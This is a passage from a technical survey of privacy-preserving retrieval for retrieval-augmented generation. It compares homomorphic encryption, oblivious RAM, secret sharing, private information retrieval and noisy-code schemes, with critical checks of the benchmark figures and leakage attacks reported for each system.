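| FSkNN | 26 s | 1,978 s | 435 MB |
| MSecKNN | 45 s | 2,138 s | 3,206 MB |
| PDQ | 218 s | 4,107 s | 41 MB |

PRAG-I had a recall of 72.45% and PRAG-II 74.45%, so replacing comparisons with polynomials lowered recall by only two percentage points. Both modes missed about a quarter of the relevant results. Li and colleagues say that PRAG-II makes the same choices as an unencrypted search of the same design. If so, most of the misses come from the design, for example searching only a few clusters, and better encryption wouldn't recover them.

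PRAG-II takes six times as long and sends 19 times as much data for a two-point gain in recall. The tests ran on a single server, but over a 50-megabit-per-second connection, moving 78.5 MB would take about 12.6 seconds, longer than the reported search, and each round of decisions would add more delay.

The reported times are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own operation counts. The paper estimates that one round of clustering 100,000 vectors around 100 centres takes ten million encrypted inner products. Even if set-up took only one round, finishing in 398 seconds would require about 25,000 products a second on eight virtual processor cores. Kurilenko's server computed about 2,600 a second with 16 workers, using a less computationally demanding kind of product with readable vectors. Dense packing or fewer centres might explain the difference. The paper also estimates that a search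 and an insertion need roughly the same number of inner products, in the hundreds, but it reports 1.29 seconds for a search in PRAG-I and 7 milliseconds for an insertion.

### What the server learns from the search path

Encrypting the vectors doesn't hide which ones the server reads. Li and colleagues measured this leak by simulating an attacker who watched 10,000 searches and tried to reconstruct the links in the graph. Links connect similar records, so a map of them gives the server much the same information as seeing which records come back together.

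PRAG-I has two countermeasures. The client can add dummy searches that follow random paths, and the owner can periodically re-encrypt the vectors and rebuild the index.

| Dummy searches | Rebuilt every | Links recovered | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 34.7% | 72.45% |
| 30% extra | Never | 6.8% | 71.92% |
| None | 1,000 searches | 5.1% | 72.45% |
| 30% extra | 1,000 searches | 1.1% | 71.92% |

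With both countermeasures, the attacker's map was also mostly wrong, with a false positive rate of 83.5%. Searches took 1.28 times as long, not counting the rebuilding, which adds 398 seconds per 1,000 searches, or about 0.4 seconds per search. The security proof also assumes new keys for each rebuild, so the client would have to encrypt and upload every vector again.

The experiment contradicts the paper's theorem about this attack. The theorem says that an attacker's success is at most

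$$\frac{Q}{(1+\rho)\,|\mathcal{D}|}$$

where $Q$ is the number of searches between rebuilds, $\rho$ is the share of dummy searches and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of records. With 10,000 searches, 100,000 records and no dummies, the limit is 10%, but the attacker recovered 34.7% of the links. Even with both countermeasures the limit is 0.77%, against 1.1% observed. The proof assumes that a search crosses any particular link with a probability of at most one in 100,000. But one search crosses many links, and searches that start from the same entry point will cross some of them again and again.

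Isozaki and colleagues give another reason to doubt random dummy requests. In their system, an observer could recover 72% of each large cluster's nearest neighbours from the client's requests alone. Adding random dummies reduced this to 52%, but an observer who could recognise repeats of the same question could discard any request that didn't recur, which brought recovery back up to 72%. When each cluster always came with the same dummies, recovery fell to 2% and stayed there, although the time per question rose from 5.9 to 15.3 seconds. PRAG uses random dummy searches, and Li and colleagues don't report testing them with repeated questions.

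Rebuilding may also protect less than the table suggests. PRAG's description mentions new ciphertexts, clusters and graphs, but not new IDs, so the server may still be able to recognise each record.

The simulated attacker may also have been too weak. It saw only search paths, but a real PRAG server has each record's cluster assignment and adds the links itself when it inserts a record, so it could store those links instead of inferring them from searches. Li and colleagues count the cluster assignments as a leak but leave insertion out of their formal account, on the grounds that it happens offline.

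### How far "end-to-end" reaches

Li and colleagues call PRAG end-to-end private, but Yaluhin (2026) reviewed methods for both search and answering in *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found no design that keeps the data confidential from question to answer. PRAG's protection depends on a client that holds everything needed to read the index, and on an embedding model that has to see the text.

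The client keeps each cluster's centre and topic label unencrypted. Li and colleagues consider this safe because a centre is an average and doesn't expose individual records. That is reasonable for a cluster of thousands of notes, but the centre of a cluster of three notes about a rare disease is close to all three, and the cluster's label may reveal the diagnosis.

The secret key is a larger risk. PRAG has one key for the whole collection, and every device that searches needs it to decrypt the results. This works if the client is one person or one well-guarded machine. If a hospital gave the key to 500 doctors, any doctor with access to the stored ciphertexts could decrypt every vector, then try to turn the vectors back into text. Li and colleagues assume that the server doesn't collude with anyone and leave support for several keys to future work. *SecureRAG* adds attribute-based encryption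 to its homomorphic search to address this lack of access control.

PRAG's use of OpenAI's embeddings can expose the documents as well as the questions. If the prototype calls OpenAI's service, OpenAI receives the full text of every passage during set-up, even though the cloud server sees only ciphertexts. Running an open embedding model on the client's own machine would prevent this. The hospital could also run the answering model itself, since the prototype uses Qwen-3, which has downloadable weights.

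PRAG also relies on the client to store the documents. The server returns IDs, and in the published procedure the client uses them to look up the text in a local database. This helps privacy because the cloud never needs the text, but the client has to store the whole collection. A client that can do that could usually store the vectors too, since 100,000 vectors of 768 numbers each take about 0.3 GB. It could then search them on its own machine, without encryption or a server.

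## Can the owner of the records hide which ones it fetches from a rented server?

A host that can't read any of a hospital's records can still tell them apart by when the hospital fetches them. PRAG, which uses homomorphic encryption, partly hides this access pattern by adding dummy searches. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) removes it by moving each record to a new random place every time the client reads it.

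### Fetching one record from a shuffled tree

Path ORAM, a widely used design, stores the records in a tree of buckets. A small tree might have one bucket at the root, two below it and four leaves, numbered 1 to 4. Each bucket has a few slots, and the client fills the empty ones with dummy data, which looks the same as real data once encrypted. The client keeps a private list, the position map, that assigns every record to a leaf. A record can be in any bucket on the path from the root to its leaf, or in a small buffer on the client.

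Suppose the hospital wants a note about warfarin, which the position map assigns to leaf 3.

1. The client downloads the whole path to leaf 3 (the root, the right-hand bucket and the leaf) and finds the note in one of them.
2. It picks a new leaf for the note at random, say leaf 1, and updates the position map.
3. It encrypts everything afresh and writes the same three buckets back. The paths to leaves 3 and 1 share only the root, so the note goes there, or stays in the buffer if the root is full.

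When a doctor needs the same note an hour later, the client downloads the path to leaf 1. The host has now seen a request for leaf 3 and then one for leaf 1. A request for a different note would also have had a one-in-four chance of going to each leaf, so the host can't tell a repeated search from a new one.

Each fetch moves far more data than the record itself. In a tree with about a million leaves, every path has 21 buckets. With four slots per bucket, the client downloads 84 blocks to get one record and then uploads 84 blocks.

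### Compass: walking a graph through oblivious storage

Compass stores each vector, with its list of links, as one ORAM block. The client runs the HNSW search and the server only stores blocks, so neither has to compute on encrypted numbers. But HNSW is designed for data that can be read quickly. On a million image vectors, Zhu and colleagues found that a single accurate search took 36 steps and visited more than 1,000 vectors.

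To fetch fewer vectors, the client keeps a compressed copy of each one, at 1% to 3% of the original size. These copies are too rough to rank the results, but they show which of a vector's neighbours lie roughly in the direction of the question, and the client fetches only the best 12 or so. It also requests the neighbours of up to 16 promising candidates at once, because it will probably need them soon. In a small example graph, the two changes together cut a search from 7 steps and 13 vectors to 4 steps and 7 vectors.

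Compass also groups the fetches in each step into one request and waits until the user has the results before writing data back to the server. In a test by Zhu and colleagues on 8.8 million web passages, using plain Path ORAM instead raised round trips from 16 to 2,500 and made each search take 209 seconds, about 20 times as long.

Some questions need a longer walk than others, and the length of the walk could reveal the question. Compass therefore fixes the number of requests and pads each one to a set size. If the client already has a block it needs, it requests a random unused path instead.

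The 2025 version of Compass uses a different design, Ring ORAM. Zhu and colleagues report that each search takes 0.6 to 1.3 seconds on collections of 100,000 to about 9 million vectors, over a 400-megabit connection with an 80-millisecond round trip. Search quality is only slightly lower than without protection. MRR@10 averages one divided by the position of the first relevant result, and on the web passages Compass scored 0.35, compared with 0.36 for an unprotected HNSW search and 0.37 for a full comparison.

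Hiding the fetches takes more storage. In the earlier version, the web passages' vectors took 78 GB on the server, compared with 25 GB unprotected. Hua and colleagues put the server's storage overhead at 3.2 to 6.8 times. The client needed 334 MB, or about 38 bytes per vector, which would come to 38 GB for a billion vectors. Das, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reach a billion vectors in *BiSON*, using a form of ORAM designed for disks. They report up to 28 times less traffic than Compass and up to 23.5 times lower latency.

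Sharing an index is awkward too, because the position map changes with every fetch. A hospital with 500 doctors would probably need one trusted machine of its own to hold the map and run everyone's searches. (Rathee and colleagues instead run oblivious storage inside protected hardware, which a later section covers.)

Compass returns the IDs of the best-matching passages, not their text. If the hospital then downloads those passages from the host as ordinary encrypted files, the host sees which ones it fetched. To prevent this, the hospital has to keep the text itself or fetch it by a method that hides the choice.

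### MESS: noise in place of shuffling

ORAM needs several round trips because the client has to see one batch of vectors before it can choose the next. MESS, released in July 2026, lets the host do the whole search in one round trip.

Cui and colleagues turn each embedding into a short binary code, using hash functions that give similar vectors mostly the same bits. The client flips some of the bits at random and uploads the noisy code with an encrypted copy of the original vector. To search, it sends a noisy code for the question. The host finds the stored codes that differ from this one in the fewest bits and returns their encrypted vectors. The client decrypts these and ranks them by their exact similarity to the question.

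The noise pushes many true neighbours far down the host's list. With a single graph of image vectors, the search found only 57% of them even when the host returned 1,500 candidates. MESS therefore builds 64 graphs, each with its own hash function, and puts every record in 16 of them with fresh noise each time. A record that does badly in one graph may do well in another. If each graph had a 20% chance of returning a true neighbour, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one of the 16 returned it would be

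$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97$$

In the tests, going from one copy of each record to 16 raised recall on the image vectors from 57.0% to 95.7%.

Cui and colleagues also ran Compass on the same machine:

| Collection | Network | Compass | MESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-search passages (1.5 million) | Fast | 0.34 s | 0.02 s |
| Health-search passages (1.5 million) | Slow | 5.04 s | 3.57 s |
| Web passages (8.8 million) | Fast | 0.61 s | 0.13 s |
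| Web passages (8.8 million) | Slow | 7.76 s | 6.00 s |

MESS is clearly faster on the fast network, but the slow-network times are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues' own figures for Compass, at the same connection speed and delay, are at most 1.3 seconds, perhaps because they stop timing before the write-back. By those figures, Compass would be faster than MESS on both collections. But MESS moves only 18 MB per search of the web passages, compared with 227 MB for Compass. At 400 megabits per second, 18 MB should take about 0.4 seconds, so most of MESS's six seconds may come from how the test used the connection.

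MESS also searched 100 million image vectors in about 53 milliseconds per search on the fast network. But it stores sixteen encrypted copies of the vectors, so 25 GB of vectors takes up about 400 GB, not counting the codes and the graphs.

MESS has a much weaker privacy guarantee than ORAM. The host sees the noisy codes, the graphs, the path of every search and the candidates it returns. The more two questions' codes differ, the less MESS protects them. If the client flips 12% of a question's bits, the highest rate in the 100-million-vector test, each differing bit adds $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ to ε. Two questions that differ in five bits, counted across all the graphs, have an ε of about 10, which is very weak protection. Questions on different topics probably differ in many more bits. The stored codes also have to keep similar records close together for search to work, so the host can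 probably group records roughly by topic.

If a client asks the same question many times, the host could average the noisy versions of its code to remove the noise. To prevent this, the client adds noise to each question's code once, saves the result, and adds a little fresh noise to the saved code each time it asks. Averaging then recovers only the saved noisy code.

Repeated questions still produce similar codes, though. If the fresh noise flips 5% of the bits, the codes for two copies of the same question differ in about 9.5% of their bits, while those for unrelated questions should differ in about half. Cui and colleagues say the host can't link repeated questions, but their formal bound on this leak grows with the number of bits the client sends, so it may offer little protection in practice.

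### Splitting every number between servers

An ORAM client reads whatever it fetches, so ORAM suits an owner who searches its own records, but not a hospital that lets outside researchers ask questions without giving them the whole collection. Secret sharing can handle the hospital's case by splitting both the records and the questions among servers.

Suppose a hospital wants to store the number 17, and all sums wrap around at 100. It picks a random number, 64, for the first server and gives the second server 53:

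$$64 + 53 = 117 \equiv 17 \pmod{100}$$

The first server learns nothing from its 64, because the hidden number could be anything from 0 to 99, depending on the second share. The servers can still add hidden numbers without talking to each other. If they hold the number 5 as 81 and 24, the first server computes 64 + 81 = 145, which wraps to 45, and the second computes 53 + 24 = 77. Those shares add up to 122, which wraps to 22, the right answer.

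To score a record, the servers have to multiply, and for that they must communicate. Write $q$ for one number in the question and $d$ for the matching number in the record. In advance, a trusted dealer gives the servers shares of two random numbers, $r$ and $s$, and of their product. The servers exchange their shares of $q-r$ and $d-s$, so both learn these differences, but not $q$ or $d$, because neither server knows $r$ or $s$. Each can then work out its share of the product from

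$$qd = (q-r)(d-s) + (q-r)\,s + (d-s)\,r + rs$$

Comparing scores takes more communication. In *P²RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a two-server system, the user picks a threshold and sends each server one half of a key that encodes it. To test a record, the servers exchange shares of the sum of its score and a random number, which hides the score. Each server then applies its half of the key to this masked score. The two outputs are shares of 1 if the record passes the threshold and of 0 if it doesn't, and neither server can tell which.

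### Three systems built on secret sharing

*Don't forget private retrieval* (Zyskind, South and Pentland, 2023) describes a system also called PRAG, which is unrelated to the homomorphic one. The 2023 PRAG can sort the records into clusters and search only those nearest the question, without any server learning which clusters these are. It finds the top $k$ results by searching for the single best one $k$ times, so it gets slow as $k$ grows. An exact search of 100,000 vectors took up to 10 seconds for one to five results. A faster variant lets the servers see which clusters it searches, which reveals roughly what the question is about.

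P²RAG uses a threshold instead of ranking the records. After each comparison, the servers tell the user how many records passed the threshold, and the user raises or lowers it until about $k$ records pass. Finding 16 results among 131,072 records takes 13 steps. The number of steps is fixed in advance, because otherwise the servers could learn something about the question from when the user stopped. The user then fetches the matching documents with private information retrieval, the subject of the next section.

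The table gives Ming and colleagues' server times for 131,072 records, not counting network delays.

| Results returned | P²RAG | 2023 PRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.75 s | 2.84 s |
| 128 | 0.59 s | 19.5 s |
| 1,024 | 0.45 s | 144 s |

P²RAG gets slightly faster as $k$ rises because it needs fewer steps to find the threshold. It still scores every record and compares every score again at each step. With about a million records, a search for 16 results took 6.9 seconds and sent 336 MB between the servers. The user also learns a little about the collection from the counts, so the servers limit how many steps and results each user gets.

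*CoSecRAG* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) masks the question so that two servers can compute scores without secure multiplications during the search. It reports searches up to 99 times faster than P²RAG and 19 to 58 times faster than the 2023 PRAG. If both comparisons cover the same tests, the 2023 PRAG must have been faster than P²RAG in at least one, contrary to the table above, so the ranking of the older systems seems to depend on the set-up.

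| | 2023 PRAG | P²RAG | CoSecRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Three or more | Two | Two |
| Privacy fails if | Half or more of the servers collude | Both collude | Both collude |
| Work per question | Exact version: every record. Clustered version: cluster centres, then nearby records | Every record, at every step | Scores first, then discards whole clusters |
| Left out of the main timings | The dealer's preparation | The dealer's preparation and the document fetch | Reports preparation time separately |

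Zyskind and colleagues say two servers are enough, but they also assume that fewer than half of the servers are dishonest. With two servers, both would have to be honest, so the useful minimum is three.

The dealer affects speed, but it must also be trusted, because it knows the random numbers that hide everything the servers exchange. A dealer working with either server could unmask the records. Ming and colleagues suggest that the data owner could act as the dealer.

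### Who would run the second server?

All three systems depend on operators who never combine what they hold. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, point out that one organisation can't provide this separation by itself because it is a single party. If a hospital rents both servers from one cloud company, that company holds both shares of every record and can add them to recover it.

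Ming and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that law, cost or conflicting business interests can prevent collusion, and that separate attackers may be unable to coordinate. They cite two products that split trust. Signal spreads a key-recovery service across protected hardware from different manufacturers, and Coinbase divides trust between its own server and the user's device. Neither example involves two independent companies storing a large document collection and exchanging hundreds of megabytes for a search.

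*Flock* is designed to make separate operators easier to arrange. The user's software automatically sets up servers on different clouds, so the application provider doesn't have to negotiate with each partner or control their servers. It has run on three major clouds with eight applications. This helps with the shared-cloud problem, but not with legal orders. A court with authority over both operators could demand both shares, and the hospital and its patients might not find out. This would be harder if the operators were in different countries. With Compass, the host could hand over only ciphertext, because the client holds the key.

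The hospital could also run one of the servers itself, and it would have a strong reason not to collude. But each share is as large as the data it hides, so the hospital would need to store as much data as the whole collection and do half the computation. As with the homomorphic PRAG, it could then probably search the records on its own machine instead, unless it wanted to hide the researchers' questions from itself.

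## Can a user search someone else's collection without revealing the question?

The records in a public medical library aren't secret, so a user only needs to hide the question. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a user fetch an item from a server without revealing which one.

### Fetching one item out of four

Suppose a server holds the numbers 17, 42, 8 and 5, and a user wants the third. The user sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0, which the server can't tell apart. Homomorphic encryption lets the server multiply each one by the matching item and add up the results:

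$$17\,E(0) + 42\,E(0) + 8\,E(1) + 5\,E(0) = E(8)$$

The user decrypts this and gets 8. The server has done the same work as it would have for any other item.

With a million items, the user would have to upload a million ciphertexts. SimplePIR, a scheme that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Amora*, describe and build on, avoids this by arranging the items in a square. Put 17 and 42 in the top row and 8 and 5 in the bottom row. The user now asks for the left column by sending $E(1)$ and $E(0)$, and the server returns one ciphertext per row:

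$$17\,E(1) + 42\,E(0) = E(17), \qquad 8\,E(1) + 5\,E(0) = E(8)$$

A million items then take about 1,000 ciphertexts in each direction. The user also receives the rest of the column (here, the 17), which is harmless in a public library.

*PILLAR* (2026) gives the standard 1997 definition of privacy for a single server, under which no efficient program monitoring the server can distinguish a request for one item from a request for any other. A series of requests is also private, as long as the number of requests depends only on public settings.

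The server has to process every item, because skipping one would reveal that the user didn't want it. *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography* (2026) cites proofs that, without advance preparation, the server's work must grow in proportion to the size of the database.

The user can get around this limit by preparing in advance. Suppose the user first downloads all four numbers and keeps only the sum of items 1 and 3, which is 25, and a copy of item 4, which is 5. To fetch item 3 later, the user asks for the sum of items 1 and 4, using item 4 in place of item 3. The server reads two items and returns 22. The user subtracts 5 to get 17, then subtracts 17 from 25 to get 8. With a million items, each sum would cover about 1,000, so the server would read about 1,000 items instead of a million.

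This requires the user to download the whole database at the start. *SPIDER* (2026) explains that each stored sum (a "hint") also works only once. If the user sent nearly the same list of items twice, the server could compare the lists and see which item had changed. In theory the server could do the preparation instead, and a 2023 construction makes the work per request almost independent of the database's size, but none of the search systems below uses it.

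### Searching a public collection

PIR requires the user to know where an item is stored, but someone with a question doesn't know which passages answer it. *PILLAR* solves this for keyword search, which is easier than searching by meaning, with a hash function that turns each word into a row number in the server's table. The user's device works out the row for "warfarin" and fetches it. The device always makes the same number of requests, however many words the question has.

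Tiptoe, a private web search engine, groups pages into clusters and gives every user a list of the cluster centres. The user's device picks the centre nearest to the question. It then sends a selector like the one above, but with the encrypted embedding of the question in place of the 1 and encrypted zeros for every other cluster. The server multiplies this by its whole index, and the user gets back the scores of the pages in the chosen cluster.

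Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues (2023), in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, searched 360 million web pages this way on 45 servers. Each search took 2.7 seconds and transferred 56.9 MiB, about three-quarters of it before the user typed a query. Their system, Tiptoe, needs no protected hardware, and its privacy doesn't depend on separate companies not colluding.

Search quality suffers because the best page may be in a cluster that the user didn't pick. An ordinary search engine can look through several more clusters with little extra work, but a private search needs another resource-intensive request for each one. *PIR 3*, a Stanford lecture on the system, concludes that the results can't compete with those of non-private search, and puts the storage needed on the user's device at 300 MiB.

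*Wally*, a system from Apple (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), reduces the server's work by telling it which clusters users want. Each device encrypts the question's embedding but sends the cluster number openly, through an anonymisation service that removes the user's address. The device also sends a few fake questions to random clusters, and it sends both real and fake questions at random times. The server sees how many questions each cluster receives, but some are fake and none includes the user's name.

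For batches of 500,000 questions on a database of 3.2 million entries, Wally needed one or two fake questions per real one to achieve differential privacy at ε = 0.1, where ε limits what the server can learn about any one user's questions. Wally handled 7 to 29 times as many questions per second as Tiptoe and transferred 6.7 to 31 times less data.

Those savings depend on having many users, because each user must send more fake questions as the number of users falls. A batch of 500 questions would need roughly a thousand times as many fakes per user. Batching also makes people wait, which matters less for labelling photos in the background, Apple's example, than for a doctor with a question. The ε values add up across batches, so someone who takes part in 100 batches has a total ε of 10 by the simplest count.

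Wally also assumes that the anonymisation service never colludes with the server. Asi and colleagues argue that such a service has many customers and would lose them if it colluded. This is a stronger commercial deterrent than most pairs of servers face, but users still have to trust two organisations not to collude.

PACMANN uses a graph instead of clusters. The user's device walks through the graph, as in HNSW, and fetches each vector and its links with PIR. This finds more of the right passages, but the device must first download the whole database. On the 3.2 million entries, Asi and colleagues put its storage at 614 MB and its traffic at 61 MB per question, including a share of the initial download. Wally needs about 1/15,000 as much storage.

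*Amora*, released in October 2026, also searches a graph. Each PACMANN request returns a single vector with its links, whereas Amora divides the graph into groups of closely linked vectors and uses SimplePIR to get a whole group's scores with one request. It stores vectors and links in separate grids because a search needs scores for many vectors but follows the links of only a few. In tests on up to 10 million vectors, Amora was more accurate than PACMANN and moved 93% to 99% less data during searches, not counting the data each user downloads beforehand. The server has to read its entire database to answer a request, although it can answer several requests in one pass.

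*RAGtime-PIANO* (Januszewicz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes back to clusters but hides which clusters the user chooses. The server scores the encrypted question against the cluster centres, and the user then uses PIR to fetch the embeddings from the best clusters, and then the best documents. *PIR-RAG* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also combines clusters with PIR. Neither design can find a passage in a cluster that the user doesn't fetch.

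### Hiding the documents from the user as well

A legal publisher that sells searches of its archive can't rely on PIR alone, because PIR protects only the user. The user may receive a whole column of the grid, or every embedding in a cluster, and could try to turn those embeddings back into text.

In RemoteRAG, the user sends a noisy version of the question's embedding. The provider picks out the documents around it, then scores them against an encrypted copy of the exact embedding. The noise is meant to give metric differential privacy, in which the protection for two questions depends on how far apart they are:

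$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x) \in S] \le e^{\kappa\, d(x, x')}\, \Pr[\mathcal{M}(x') \in S]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is what the provider sees for question $x$, $d$ is the distance between the two questions' vectors, and $\kappa$ sets the amount of noise. The provider can hardly distinguish two questions whose vectors are very close, but the limit loosens exponentially with distance. Papers often use ε for $\kappa$.

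RemoteRAG's weak point is that it can add only a little noise. Hua and colleagues ran it at ε = 15,360 on embeddings of 768 numbers. The usual noise for this guarantee has a typical length of 768 / 15,360 = 0.05, added to a vector of length 1. Morris and colleagues needed noise of length about 0.28 to stop most of their inversion attack, and an amount close to RemoteRAG's barely weakened it.

PANTHER hides both the question and the collection using PIR, homomorphic encryption, secret sharing between user and provider, and garbled circuits, which let two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. It uses only one server and doesn't send the provider a noisy version of the question to study. But Kurilenko cites figures of 18 seconds and 284 MB per search on 10 million vectors, and PANTHER ran out of memory on Hua and colleagues' 256 GB machine with a million text embeddings.

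Pisces searches by both meaning and keywords. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) report that its accuracy is within 1.87% of an unprotected search when judged against the test sets' correct passages. On the largest collection, finding ten results took 161 seconds by meaning and 266 seconds by keyword.

Pisces also reveals more to the user than its stated goals allow. Liang and colleagues say the user shouldn't learn anything sensitive in the documents, or even which ones the system retrieved. But under their protocol, the user learns the index numbers of the best passages and how often each word of the question appears in every passage in the collection. A user who searched for a patient's surname would learn how many notes contain it.

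### A shortlist, encrypted scores and ten keys

Hua and colleagues avoid running expensive cryptography over the whole collection by letting the provider learn roughly what the question is about. A search has four steps:

1. The user's device turns the question into a code of 256 bits, with some randomness, and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider finds the $K$ documents whose codes differ from it in the fewest bits. It starts sending this shortlist to the user, with each document encrypted under its own key.
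3. The device sends an encrypted copy of the question's exact embedding. The provider scores each shortlisted document against it and returns the encrypted scores, which the device decrypts.
4. The user picks the best $k$ documents, say ten, and gets their keys through oblivious transfer.

In oblivious transfer, a receiver picks one of several items. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the others. Here the items are the keys to an encrypted shortlist. The user holds the whole shortlist but can open only ten documents, and the provider doesn't know which ten. Each key is 128 bits long, so this step takes the same amount of work for long documents as for short ones.

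One test question asked who made the poppies at the Tower of London. The documents with the closest codes were about 10 Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage with the answer ranked 1,439th, but it was on the shortlist of 3,000, and encrypted scoring moved it up to fifth.

MESS also sends noisy binary codes. It compensates for the noise by searching many differently coded copies of the records, but each extra code reveals more about the question. Hua and colleagues send one code per question and compensate with a longer shortlist. They also add the noise differently, by turning the question's vector in a random direction before rounding it to bits. On Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, their method kept 99% of the ranking quality at ε = 64 with 3,000 candidates, while flipping bits independently at the same nominal ε kept 24%.

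### How good and how fast is it?

The table gives NDCG@10 for one of the two embedding models tested. A full search compares the question with every document and has no privacy protection.

| Collection | Documents | Full search | Shortlist of 500, no noise | Shortlist of 3,000, ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciDocs | 25,657 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 0.585 | 0.579 | 0.580 |
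| DBpedia-Entity | 4.6 million | 0.427 | 0.422 | Not tested |
| Climate-FEVER | 5.4 million | 0.263 | 0.279 | Not tested |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.845 |

The shortlist reduces quality very little. The paper's main result is that 200 to 500 candidates nearly match a full search on five collections, but those tests included no privacy noise. Hua and colleagues tested the noise on only three of the five.

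They also timed whole answers, using a 32-billion-parameter language model to write 128 tokens. Without protection, this took 5.75 seconds, nearly all of it spent writing. Protection added 0.12 seconds with a shortlist of 500 candidates and 0.57 seconds with 3,000. The lower figure is a little optimistic, because keeping 99.4% of the ranking quality at ε = 64 took 2,000 candidates, which added 0.38 seconds. On 500 test questions, the unprotected system and the protected one with 3,000 candidates each gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time.

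Those times are for a 10-gigabit connection and a large server. At 100 megabits per second, a search with 3,000 candidates took 1.2 seconds and transferred 13.65 MB, most of it documents that the user couldn't open.

Hua and colleagues also ran four other systems on the same machine. The table gives the seconds per search at one gigabit per second.

| System | SciDocs (25,657) | Touché (382,545) | Natural Questions (1 million) |
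|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| P²RAG | 0.16 | 2.25 | 5.01 |
| RemoteRAG | 3.00 | 5.26 | 7.17 |
| PANTHER | 8.13 | 20.39 | Out of memory |
| Pisces | 16.6 | About 175 | Unfinished after 27 minutes |

The new system is clearly the fastest, even though P²RAG, the two-server system of Ming and colleagues, used more processor threads and its times excluded preparation. The new system also had an advantage, because its shortlists of 292, 104 and 1,956 candidates were the shortest that kept 99% of NDCG@10 on the same test questions. A provider with new questions would have to guess the right length and leave a margin.

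PANTHER was configured to return 99% of the top ten documents that a full search would return, which is a stricter standard than keeping 99% of NDCG@10. On Climate-FEVER, the noise-free shortlist of 500 kept only 71% of the original top ten but still scored higher than the full search. PANTHER might have been faster if it had been allowed to return different but equally good documents.

The systems also differ in how much privacy they offer. PANTHER and P²RAG are designed to hide the question's topic as well as its details, although P²RAG needs two servers that don't collude. Hua and colleagues' system gets much of its speed by giving the provider a noisy code to search with.

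### What the provider learns from the code

Hua and colleagues define ε as the exponent for two questions whose vectors are 0.125 apart, so $\kappa = 8\varepsilon$. Two questions whose codes differ in a single bit are roughly that far apart. When the codes differ in $m$ bits, the exponent is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$. At ε = 64, the exponent is 256 for a difference of 16 bits and about 724 for unrelated questions, whose codes differ in half their bits.

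None of these limits means much in practice. Even for the closest pair, the guarantee allows the provider to see a particular code up to $e^{64}$ (about 6 × 10²⁷) times as often for one question as for the other. Hua and colleagues point out that the 2020 US Census used a total ε of 19.61, but that value limits what published statistics reveal about people's records, and it is far lower than 64.

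The evidence for privacy therefore comes mainly from attacks on the codes. One attack reconstructed texts closely enough to count as a success in 92% of cases from ordinary embeddings, 59% from the codes without noise, and 25% from the noisy codes at ε = 64. The researchers also trained a second attack on the noisy codes themselves, which is a fairer test than many defences against inversion have had. Its word-overlap score fell from 0.55 on ordinary embeddings to 0.24 on the noisy codes.

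The noise hides the topic much less well. In another test, an attacker tried to sort news articles into four topics. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.25. The table shows the attacker's scores alongside the remaining search quality on Natural Questions with 3,000 candidates.

| What the provider sees | Search quality kept | Attacker's topic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 100% | 0.89 |
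| Noisy code, ε = 64 | 99% | 0.85 |
| Noisy code, ε = 32 | 96% | 0.79 |
| Noisy code, ε = 16 | 72% | 0.67 |
| Noisy code, ε = 8 | 18% | 0.50 |

At the setting used for the speed comparison, the attacker identified topics almost as well as from an unprotected embedding. More noise would hide them better, but search would stop being useful well before the noise hid the topic. A longer shortlist only partly helps. With 10,000 candidates, ε = 32 kept 98% of the quality on Natural Questions, and each search took 3.9 seconds over a 100-megabit connection. If a lawyer searched this way while researching a case, the provider might not learn the exact question but could probably tell that it was about insider trading, for example, which may already reveal too much.

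A user's questions also reveal more together than separately. If someone repeats a question exactly, their device reuses the saved code, as in MESS but without adding fresh noise, so the provider can recognise the repeat. Related questions get fresh codes, and their ε values add up.

The shortlist can make questions recognisable too. Kurilenko studied a simpler system in which the provider sees a list of 100 candidates chosen without noise. Given half of one list, Kurilenko could pick out the other half from among other users' lists almost perfectly. Hua and colleagues' system adds noise, which should make this harder, but its provider also sees every shortlist.

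### What stops a customer from copying the archive

Oblivious transfer limits the user to $k$ documents per search, even if they cheat, but it doesn't limit the number of searches. At ten documents each, 10,000 searches could give a user every document in an archive of 100,000, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that only quotas prevent this.

The scores also leak information about the documents. Each search returns the exact score of every document on the shortlist, including those the user can't open, and each score gives one linear equation in the 768 numbers of that document's embedding. With enough different questions, a user could solve for the embedding and then try to recover the text. Kurilenko tested this on another system that returns exact scores and recovered three embeddings almost perfectly, each with 672 requests in about half a minute.

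Hua and colleagues respond by capping how many times one account may score the same document. If the cap is below 768, the equations don't have a unique solution, although an attacker who knows what embeddings usually look like could still make a good guess. Someone who opens several accounts also gets a separate allowance for each.

The provider can enforce these quotas only if it knows which account sent each question. Its customers therefore can't have the anonymity that protects Wally's users, and the provider can link the noisy codes a customer sends over many months to the same account.

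## Can protected hardware cover both the search and the writing of the answer?

In the encrypted searches described so far, the hospital decrypts the best-matching notes, and a language model then has to read them to answer the doctor's question. If an outside company runs the model, that company sees the notes that the host could not. The hospital can avoid this by running a model on its own machines, by having the company compute on encrypted text, or by sending the notes to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator.

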